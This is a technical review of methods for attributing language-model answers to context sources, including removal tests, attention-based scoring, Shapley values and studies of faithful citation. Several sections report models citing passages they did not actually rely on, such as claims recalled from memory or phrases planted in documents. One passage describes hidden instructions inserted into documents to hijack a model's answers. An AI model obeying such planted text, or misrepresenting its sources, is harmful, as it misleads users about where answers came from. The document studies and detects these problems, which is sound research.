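A source s can be a document, a sentence or a single word. The model recomputes the probability of the answer it already gave, without writing a new one. With 100 sources this takes 101 runs, one with all sources present and one for each removed source. The method also requires the probability of a fixed text, which online-only services usually don't provide, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out.

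### Removing sources at random

ContextCite removes many sources at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the documents into sentences and delete each sentence with probability 1/2, which leaves a random half of the text. They do this 32 to 256 times, compute the probability p of the original answer each time, and fit a linear model to the results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + Σ wᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than p because it has no upper or lower limit. Including a sentence with a weight of 1.8 multiplies the odds of the answer by about six.

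One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences about Antarctica and only 32 runs, which is normally too few to determine 98 weights. The 32 runs are enough because most sentences have no effect on a given statement. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

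ContextCite scores a statement in a longer answer by its probability given the text before it, which can hide the statement's dependence on a document. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during every run, so deleting the document that gives the birth date may not change the second sentence's probability.

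Removal can also find sources that nobody would cite. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B the hidden text got the highest score. The method appeared to fail in one case with Phi-3-mini, where the inserted string was designed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model refused, but the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. It also refused when the string was not inserted. A search for supporting text would not have found the sentence about the protester, because that sentence supports nothing in the response.

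In another experiment, Llama-3-8B was given only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest and asked whether its earlier answer followed from them. This check predicted the answer's correctness better than asking the same question with all the documents, so an answer is suspect if the sentences that produced it don't support it.

### Two scores for attribution methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge an attribution method by how well it predicts the effects of removing sources. The top-k log-probability drop is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the k sources with the highest scores are removed. A larger drop means the method was better at finding the sources the answer depended on.

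The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the sources further down the ranking. It removes random sets of sources, adds up the scores of those that remain, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. Suppose three documents have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
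| 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The sums put the last two rows in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order.

By definition, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, but other methods can do better when k is larger. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares several methods on Llama 3 8B, including TracLLM and AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out with less computation. MS MARCO is a set of web searches with retrieved passages.

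| Method | MS MARCO: top-1 drop | MS MARCO: top-5 drop | MS MARCO: LDS | Natural Questions: top-1 drop | Natural Questions: top-5 drop | Natural Questions: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 47.5 | 103.0 | 0.83 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 0.89 |
| AttriBoT | 49.9 | 96.3 | 0.82 | 34.2 | 53.0 | 0.86 |
| TracLLM | 46.0 | 100.5 | 0.80 | 14.3 | 54.0 | 0.62 |

Removing the top-ranked source causes the largest drop for AttriBoT on both datasets, but ContextCite has the larger drop when the top five are removed. We would expect this if some sources matter only in combination, since leave-one-out removes only one source at a time. On Natural Questions, removing TracLLM's top source causes a much smaller drop than removing the other methods' top sources, but removing its top five causes the same drop as removing ContextCite's. According to the paper, both scores tend to favour methods based on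 leave-one-out.

### How averaged attention does on this test

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention averaged over all heads and layers and summed over each sentence's tokens. They used up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, a set of news articles to summarise, and a set of questions about whole Wikipedia articles. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. The formula was the same for both models, so a good result on one model is no reason to trust an attention map from another.

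Attention rollout, which traces weights back through the layers, was less effective than the plain average. ContextCite matched or beat every alternative with only 32 runs.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

The poor result with Phi-3-mini has two possible explanations. The weights might contain little information about reliance, or averaging might bury it. In 2025 Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility with AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which gives each head h its own coefficient θ:

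score(s) = Σ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

Aₕ(s) is head h's total attention weight on the tokens of source s, averaged over the tokens of the statement. Training starts with all the coefficients equal, which gives ordinary averaged attention.

Suppose one attention head gives document 1 a weight of 0.30 and document 2 a weight of 0.10, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.60. The average weight is higher for document 2, at 0.35 against 0.175. If the first head's weights are instead multiplied by 2 and the second's by 0.1 before they are added, the total is higher for document 1, at 0.605 against 0.26.

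Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients by removing tokens. For each of 2,000 training examples, they hid 32 random sets of tokens from the model and recorded the probability it assigned to its original statement. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the statement. AT2 uses the same coefficients for every answer the model writes, while ContextCite fits new weights for each one.

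The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets covering news summaries and questions about one or several documents. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient-based measure. It performed about as well as linear models fitted separately for each example using many removals. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly.

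The attention weights in the Phi models contain information about the models' reliance on sources, but averaging hides it. This is the best evidence so far that attention can predict the effect of removing a source. But finding the useful heads required removing sources, and their location differed between models. The largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini, but were spread across the network in Llama-3.1-8B. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task being tested, so one set may work for many tasks.

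Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute attention weights. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 answers. PyPI's *AT2*, the software's page, links to ready-made coefficients for several popular models, so users of those models can skip the training.

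Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten prompts. On HotpotQA, they kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 removals.

AT2 still has weaknesses from using attention. It reads the weights from a single run with every source present, so it can't capture how sources interact when some are missing. Attention also helps determine the probabilities of all possible next words, not only the one the model writes. If "Berlin" has a probability of 0.5 and "Bonn" 0.4, the model is likely to attend to passages about both. A passage that favours "Bonn" may therefore get a high score as a source of "Berlin".

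### Gradients and changes in the whole distribution

MIRAGE, a method from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), combines removal with gradients. It compares the model's predictions with and without the documents to find which words of the answer depend on them. For each of those words, it uses gradients to estimate which document tokens affected the choice. It gives no citation for a word that the model would have written anyway, which guards against some post-rationalised citations. The drawback is that gradients describe the effect of very small changes to the input, while removing a document is a large change.

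ARC-JSD (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one sentence at a time, as leave-one-out does, but compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after. Each sentence's score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, summed over the answer's tokens.

The difference matters when a source affects only the alternatives. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" and "Bonn" 0.5 each, and removing a passage changes this to 0.5 for "Berlin" and 0.5 for "Munich". Leave-one-out scores the passage zero as a source of "Berlin" because removing it doesn't change that word's probability. The divergence is 0.35, half its maximum, so ARC-JSD detects a real effect on the model, though not on the answer it gave. A divergence, like an attention weight, has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the passage helped or hurt the answer.

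### Two documents with the same fact

Removing documents one at a time is misleading in the earlier case where documents 1 and 2 both name Berlin as the capital. Suppose the probabilities are:

| Documents present | Probability of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only one, either 1 or 2 | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either document alone lowers the probability by 0.01, so leave-one-out shows almost no reliance on either, even though removing both lowers it by 0.85. ARC-JSD can miss this effect for the same reason, and gradients may miss it too, because they measure the effect of small changes made while both documents are present.

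The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles this case better. It is a document's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the documents one by one. If document 1 comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94, a gain of 0.84. If it comes second, it adds 0.01. The average is 0.425. Document 2 has the same value, and together they account for the full gain of 0.85.

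*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents in a framework called RAG-E. Exact values require the model's output for every subset of the documents: 32 subsets for five documents and more than a million for twenty. According to the paper, this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and it is unrealistic to assume the documents are independent, because those retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

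A linear model like ContextCite's, fitted to the plain probabilities in this example, also gives each document 0.425. It therefore predicts that removing one document would lower the probability by 0.425, but the real drop is 0.01. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail in this way when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the LDS on removals that weren't used in the fit. In this example, however, the LDS is 1, the highest possible score, because the model correctly predicts that the probability is higher with two documents than with one, and higher with one than with none. The LDS doesn't measure the size of those differences.

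The linear scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. If there are five copies and any one is enough to keep the probability at 0.95, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.17. In the linear model, a copy changes the probability only when the other four are missing, so its weight is 0.85/16, or about 0.05. On average, only one random deletion in 32 removes all five.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. In one of ContextCite's examples, Llama-3-8B correctly said that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, and no sentence of the supplied article scored above 0.04. The model may have known this from training, or it could have relied on the article without needing any particular sentence, since an article about a politician probably mentions his party many times.

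Researchers also disagree about how copies should be scored. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* adds near-duplicates of passages to the prompt and faults a method for dividing the credit among them. By that standard, giving 0.85 to one document would be better than giving 0.425 to each of the two. A single clear citation may be easier for a reader to use, but someone deciding whether document 2 can safely be removed needs to know that it has a duplicate.

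### How common repetition is

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in long documents with text, tables and charts. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. In a larger sample, the figure for financial reports was 14 out of 26. In a second benchmark, which supplies 15 retrieved passages and images per question, 52% of questions involved a fact that more than one of these items could establish. A language model did the labelling, and two people who checked a sample found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the true rates are probably higher.

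The researchers then covered facts with gray boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced the text with a placeholder, and asked the questions again. Each prompt had six pages and included at least one copy of the fact. The table shows how many initially correct answers stayed correct. The last column is for other facts, which had no known copies.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Marked location covered | All known copies covered | Facts without copies, covered |
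|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering the marked location made no difference but covering every copy did. Someone who removed only one location would wrongly conclude that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models. Some answers survived both tests because the fact was still visible somewhere, such as in a figure, so the true effect may be larger.

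ContextCite had the same difficulty on these prompts. When a fact had no copies, the best-ranked block containing the marked evidence had an average rank of 2.7. When there were copies, its average rank was 13 and its score was about a third as high. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of the single block without copies, as the linear example with two documents would predict.

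The EVICT method covers the region that a model cites and withholds the model's answer if it stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked location, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers about repeated facts.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to find the copies automatically and cover them together. When a language model found the copies, the share of Qwen2.5-VL's answers that survived fell to 37.9%, compared with 24.1% when they covered the whole text block around every known copy. This tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but no combination of removals can show which copy the model used. Changing one copy to "Hamburg" wouldn't show this either, because it would add a contradiction that wasn't in the original prompt.

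### Training attention on single removals

Attention may help here, because a model can attend to both copies even if it needs only one. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Jevidence*. They trained a linear formula to predict leave-one-out scores from attention in language models that choose among fixed options without writing any text. The formula resembles AT2 but also uses attention from the positions just before the end of the prompt, which accounted for most of its advantage over AT2.

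They then compared the formula with leave-one-out on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. In 20 of 24 models, the formula's top choice matched the marked evidence more often than leave-one-out's did, even though the formula was trained only on leave-one-out scores. It was also at least 33 times faster in the models they timed.

The two methods were about equal when removing one passage could change the model's decision. The formula did better when the evidence had duplicates or when the model could answer without the document. Its success with duplicates makes sense because it learned in training what attention looks like when a passage matters, and attention to a passage may look much the same when a copy exists elsewhere.

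But the marked evidence shows which passages support the answer, not which ones the model relied on. When a model answers without needing the document, a low leave-one-out score correctly measures reliance, and a high score for the supporting passage is misleading. Jevidence also tended to find the evidence for the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one, whereas a measure of reliance should find whatever led to the error. This behavior suits the purpose of Cheng and colleagues, who state that they want evidence relevant to the question. It also suggests that attention can follow relevance more closely than reliance, even after training on removals.

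### Prompts with missing pieces

A removal test assumes that the answer becomes less likely because information is missing. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, warns that removing tokens may create unnatural inputs. If the remaining text is unlike the model's training data, the answer's probability may fall for that reason alone.

Even deleting a whole sentence can change what the others mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite's LDS was lower when they used single words as sources than when they used sentences. They suggest this may be because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, or because an answer depends on more of them.

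AT2's training is more extreme, since it hides about half of all the tokens in the documents. It blocks attention to these tokens rather than deleting them, which is less disruptive in one respect because the remaining tokens can keep their original positions. The resulting coefficients also worked well when the sources were whole sentences, so training on damaged prompts doesn't seem to have made them worse.

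Removing a whole document is usually safer, because a prompt with four documents is as normal as one with five. Removing all of them is riskier, because if the prompt still includes an instruction to answer from the documents, the model may reply that it has no information. The probability of "Berlin" will then fall sharply even if the model learned the answer in training. This could partly explain the 0.10 in the earlier example.

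A control can help separate the effect of removing a fact from the effect of damaging the page. Yuan and colleagues also covered random lines with the same total area as the facts, and this changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of the answers. Damage to the page therefore can't explain most of the drop they found when they covered every copy of the facts.

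## Telling a document's influence from the model's memory

Removing a document may not show whether the model used it if the document repeats what the model learned in training. The model can produce the same text by copying the answer or by recalling it. The later words of the book titles in the Hemingway example had this ambiguity.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named the problem in May in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. Their October paper of the same title explains why the text alone can't resolve it. Suppose one model always copies from the documents and another always recalls from memory, but both give the same answers to the same questions with the same documents. Nothing computed from the questions, documents and answers could tell the two models apart. Asking a model where its answer came from may not help either. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) raises the possibility that the model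 only checks the answer against its stored knowledge. Researchers therefore have to change the input or look inside the model.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. By this definition, the passage about West Germany that led a model to answer "Bonn" can't be a faithful citation, because it doesn't support that answer.

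Under the definition, adding irrelevant material shouldn't change a citation if the answer stays the same. The researchers tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model answered Natural Questions items from five documents, with citations. The researchers then took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a citation of that document would suggest that the model was only matching words.

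The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of its new answers. In those answers, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result. The figure measures how often the model accepted a planted phrase in one condition, and its ordinary citations could be more or less faithful. A page about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" may also look like real evidence for an answer about penguins.

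The test doesn't show that the answers came from memory either. The model could have read the answer in the original document, then looked for matching words when it added the citations. Cohere's prompt makes this quite likely because it has the model first write the answer without citations. Wallat and colleagues also point out that their test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which only examining the model's internal states could confirm.

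### Changing the fact in the document

*Cited but Unused* applies the earlier idea of changing "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in the documents. The researchers took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. They counted a new answer with the false value as coming from the documents, and one with the original value as coming from memory. They discarded most answers that contained both values or neither.

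The study used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers, and paired each question with five passages. The table shows the share of claims that came from the model's memory and how often the model attached a citation to each kind of claim.

| Model | Claims from memory | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
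| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited almost all their claims, whether the claims came from the documents or from memory, so a citation is weak evidence of which source the model used. The percentages for claims from memory are based on few claims, from six in the smallest model to 70 in Llama.

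The measured rates depend on the details of the test. The researchers at first left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates, because a true date read from a title looked like one recalled from memory. The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The model apparently relies less on a passage when its date is implausible. The test therefore measures what the model does when a document contradicts its memory, which may differ from what it did with the original document.

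In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B drew on both sources. It gave the false value, stated the true one, and objected that the passage seemed wrong. The table counts these 140 answers as coming from the documents. Without them, the model's share from memory would be 20% instead of 13.3%.

The researchers also tried using an entailment model to detect claims from memory without changing the documents a second time. It did no better than chance, even when it read only the cited passage. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they answer from memory. That explanation works for ordinary documents but not for this test, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory. A good entailment model should have detected these contradictions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the entailment model instead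 gave those claims a higher average score (0.329) than claims whose cited passages nearly always contained the stated value (0.214), which suggests that the entailment model was weak.

Leave-one-out did only slightly better than the entailment model, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. The best signal came from comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents at the disputed value, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Most of that signal comes from the run without documents, which shows whether the model already knew the fact. But a model that knows a fact may still have taken it from the documents. The researchers concluded that the detector was not accurate enough to flag citations.

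### Inside the decision to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to study the decision to add a citation. Their prompt instructed the model to cite the document if it contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the irrelevant one was a sentence of similar length and structure about something else.

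They compared the two runs by activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run into the other and measuring how the output changes. Here the output was the logit of an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus the logit of a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. The score for each patch is

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is that difference in logits. Suppose the difference is 3 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the difference from −3 to 0, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. That head restores half of the preference for citing. Copying in the opposite direction tests how much an existing citation depends on the head.

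Many heads and feed-forward networks contributed to the decision to cite, with a dense group in layers 10 to 20, and none controlled it alone. Head 8 in layer 15 (L15H8) was among the most important. Replacing its output with the one from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour. But restoring a single head in the irrelevant run typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss compare this to a logical AND. The model cites only when several conditions all hold, so repairing one is not enough if others are still unmet.

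One of these conditions seems to be that the document and the question name the same thing. The feed-forward network in the first layer modifies the vector at "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal values at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. An attention map can show that one "Uganda" attends to the other, but it can't show what information moved between them or whether the citation depended on it.

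Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's internal state at the answer token, "Kampala", to strongly influence whether it cites a document, as it should if the model cites the document because it took the answer from there. That state had an effect, but it was not among the strongest influences. Some effect in the late layers is unavoidable, because the model predicts the bracket from the last token of the answer. They conclude that a shallow process may determine whether the model cites, running alongside the process that produces the answer.

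This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A model that takes its answer from the document must also match "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the text, so matching names isn't evidence of an unfaithful citation. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mentioning Uganda from the effect of giving its capital. Including a sentence such as "Entebbe is a city in Uganda" would have separated them. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so, as they acknowledge, they couldn't test whether the two processes overlap.

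They then multiplied the outputs of the important components by a constant. A factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. A factor of 0.6, applied to the components that citations depended on most, removed nine of 13 unwanted citations. Across all the questions, larger factors produced more correct citations when the documents were relevant, but also slightly more unwanted citations when they were irrelevant. The components seem to largely control how readily the model cites.

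They then used the same components on 6,808 HotpotQA questions. They counted citations as correct only if the model cited every required document and no others. A factor of 1.2 raised the rate of correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. With a factor of 1.3, both the answer and the citations were right for 124 questions, up from four originally. The model still failed on about 98% of the questions. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a number in brackets.

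### A trace of training in the hidden states

The May paper by Yu and colleagues looks for a sign that the model had seen a document in training, since only then could it be repeating that document from memory. They ran each model with and without the document and compared its hidden states, the vectors that its layers produce, at the last position of the prompt. For each layer, they found the direction v along which the differences between the two runs varied most. The layer's score is

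score = (state with document − state without document) · v

A classifier then used the scores of 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document had been in the training data.

The test used 250 Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which were probably in the training data, and half from after February 2018, which probably were not. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the passage reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

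The strongest layers were 6 and 21 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from only 50 passages, and some layers scored below 0.3, far worse than guessing, so the pattern is probably noisy. Yu and colleagues also tested the average attention from the last position to the document. Across three models, its mean AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the hidden states, though attention did slightly better on Mistral.

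On another collection, MIMIR, the method fell to chance, scoring 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attributed this to a difference in origin between MIMIR's two groups of texts, but such a difference should make the groups easier to separate.

Their October paper suggests a better explanation, which is that the hidden states may have reflected the age of the text. Passages from different years use different words, and a classifier that only counted words separated the same 250 Wikipedia passages with an AUROC of 0.965, higher than that of any of the nine models.

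The October paper also repeats the test with models whose training data are known. For five Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues compared passages used before a certain training step with passages scheduled for later. The AUROC was between 0.505 and 0.510. For OLMo-2-7B it was 0.508, but that test was likely to detect an effect only if the true AUROC was about 0.57 or more.

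These aren't the nine models from May, so the new results don't prove that larger models' hidden states contain no such trace. But Yu and colleagues now keep the earlier result in an appendix as "discovery evidence" and no longer treat it as evidence of verified training exposure. The October paper in effect replaces the May paper's main claim without retracting it.

Even a perfect test of whether a page was in the training data wouldn't identify the source of an answer. A retrieved page can also have been in the training data, and the model can have learned the same fact from other pages. The May paper states that its method "does not certify which source an individual generation used".

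### When the document and memory disagree

The rest of the October paper is about conflicts. Yu and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered consistently without documents, then gave the model a passage with a different answer. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to 113 of these questions.

| Passage | Remembered answer | False answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the false answer | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
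| Gives the false answer, reworded | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Gives the false answer, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Gives both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

Rewording the passage made little difference and shuffling it made a large one, so the model responded to the passage's meaning and not just its words. The original problem returns in the last row, where the passage also contains the remembered answer and the model could have taken it from either source.

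How often a model follows the passage also depends on the questions. On another dataset, Llama gave the false answer 94% of the time.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which answer the model would give. They compared its hidden states for two nearly identical passages, one with the false answer and one with the remembered answer. The size of the difference predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.868 for ContextCite and 0.593 for the signed score from the May paper. This makes sense because a model that ignores the passage should have similar hidden states for both versions.

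The signed direction was more useful for changing which source the model followed. When Yu and colleagues added it to the hidden states, 24 of 110 answers from Llama switched from the remembered answer to the one in the passage. Changes of the same size in random directions switched none. When the passage agreed with the model's memory, accuracy stayed at 97.8%. The experiment shows that a particular change in the hidden states can alter the model's choice of source, whereas an attention map shows only how much weight each token received.

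All of this requires the document to conflict with the model's memory. Yu and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify the source of an answer when the two agree.

### Tracing the path from document to answer

An attribution graph gives a more detailed picture of a single answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for retrieval-augmented generation in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. Each node is a token, and each link shows how much the internal state at one token contributed to the state at another and, through that second state, to the answer.

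To calculate the links, they replaced each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a network that imitates it with a small number of active features, and held the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. The remaining computation is linear, so contributions multiply along a path and add across paths. If a document token reaches the answer through two links in sequence, with strengths 0.5 and 0.4, that path contributes 0.2. A second path contributing −0.1 would reduce the total to 0.1.

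The graph addresses several weaknesses of attention maps. It can follow information that moves from a document to the question and then to the answer. It also includes the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, which attention rollout leaves out. ReDeEP measured the feed-forward networks too, but as a separate score. However, because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one document and not another. If removing a document would shift attention to a second copy of the same fact, the graph won't show that shift.

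Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of three sets of questions that require several passages. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more links between tokens, and depended less on a single central token. Concentrated attention was therefore associated with incorrect answers, though people often assume it is a good sign. This may be partly because these questions need evidence from several places. The model also wrote out its reasoning, and the length of that reasoning could explain some of the differences.

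A classifier trained on the graphs predicted whether an answer was correct. On average, its accuracy was 11.5% higher than the language model's when judging its own answers. Guo and colleagues call the incorrect answers "unfaithful", but they labelled answers only by whether another language model judged them correct. A correct answer recalled from memory therefore counts as faithful, and a wrong answer copied from a misleading passage counts as unfaithful. So the classifier hasn't been shown to distinguish answers drawn from documents from those recalled from memory.

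Guo and colleagues also examined 667 questions whose passages included both useful and distracting material. In the first eight layers, correct answers had stronger links among the question's tokens, while incorrect answers had stronger links from the question to the parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. They take this as a sign that the model had focused on passages that resembled the question before interpreting it.

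They tested this by changing the attention weights during generation. In the early layers, they multiplied the weights among question tokens by 1.5 and the weights on the documents by 0.5. In later layers, they also strengthened the attention between the question and the text the model had written. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

One question asked which character a singer played in the film *Country Strong*. The original model gave only the singer's name, Tim McGraw, while the altered model went on to name the character, James Canter. The result suggests that less attention to the documents in the early layers may sometimes help. But Guo and colleagues made all three changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. It also can't show whether the altered model found "James Canter" in a passage or remembered it.
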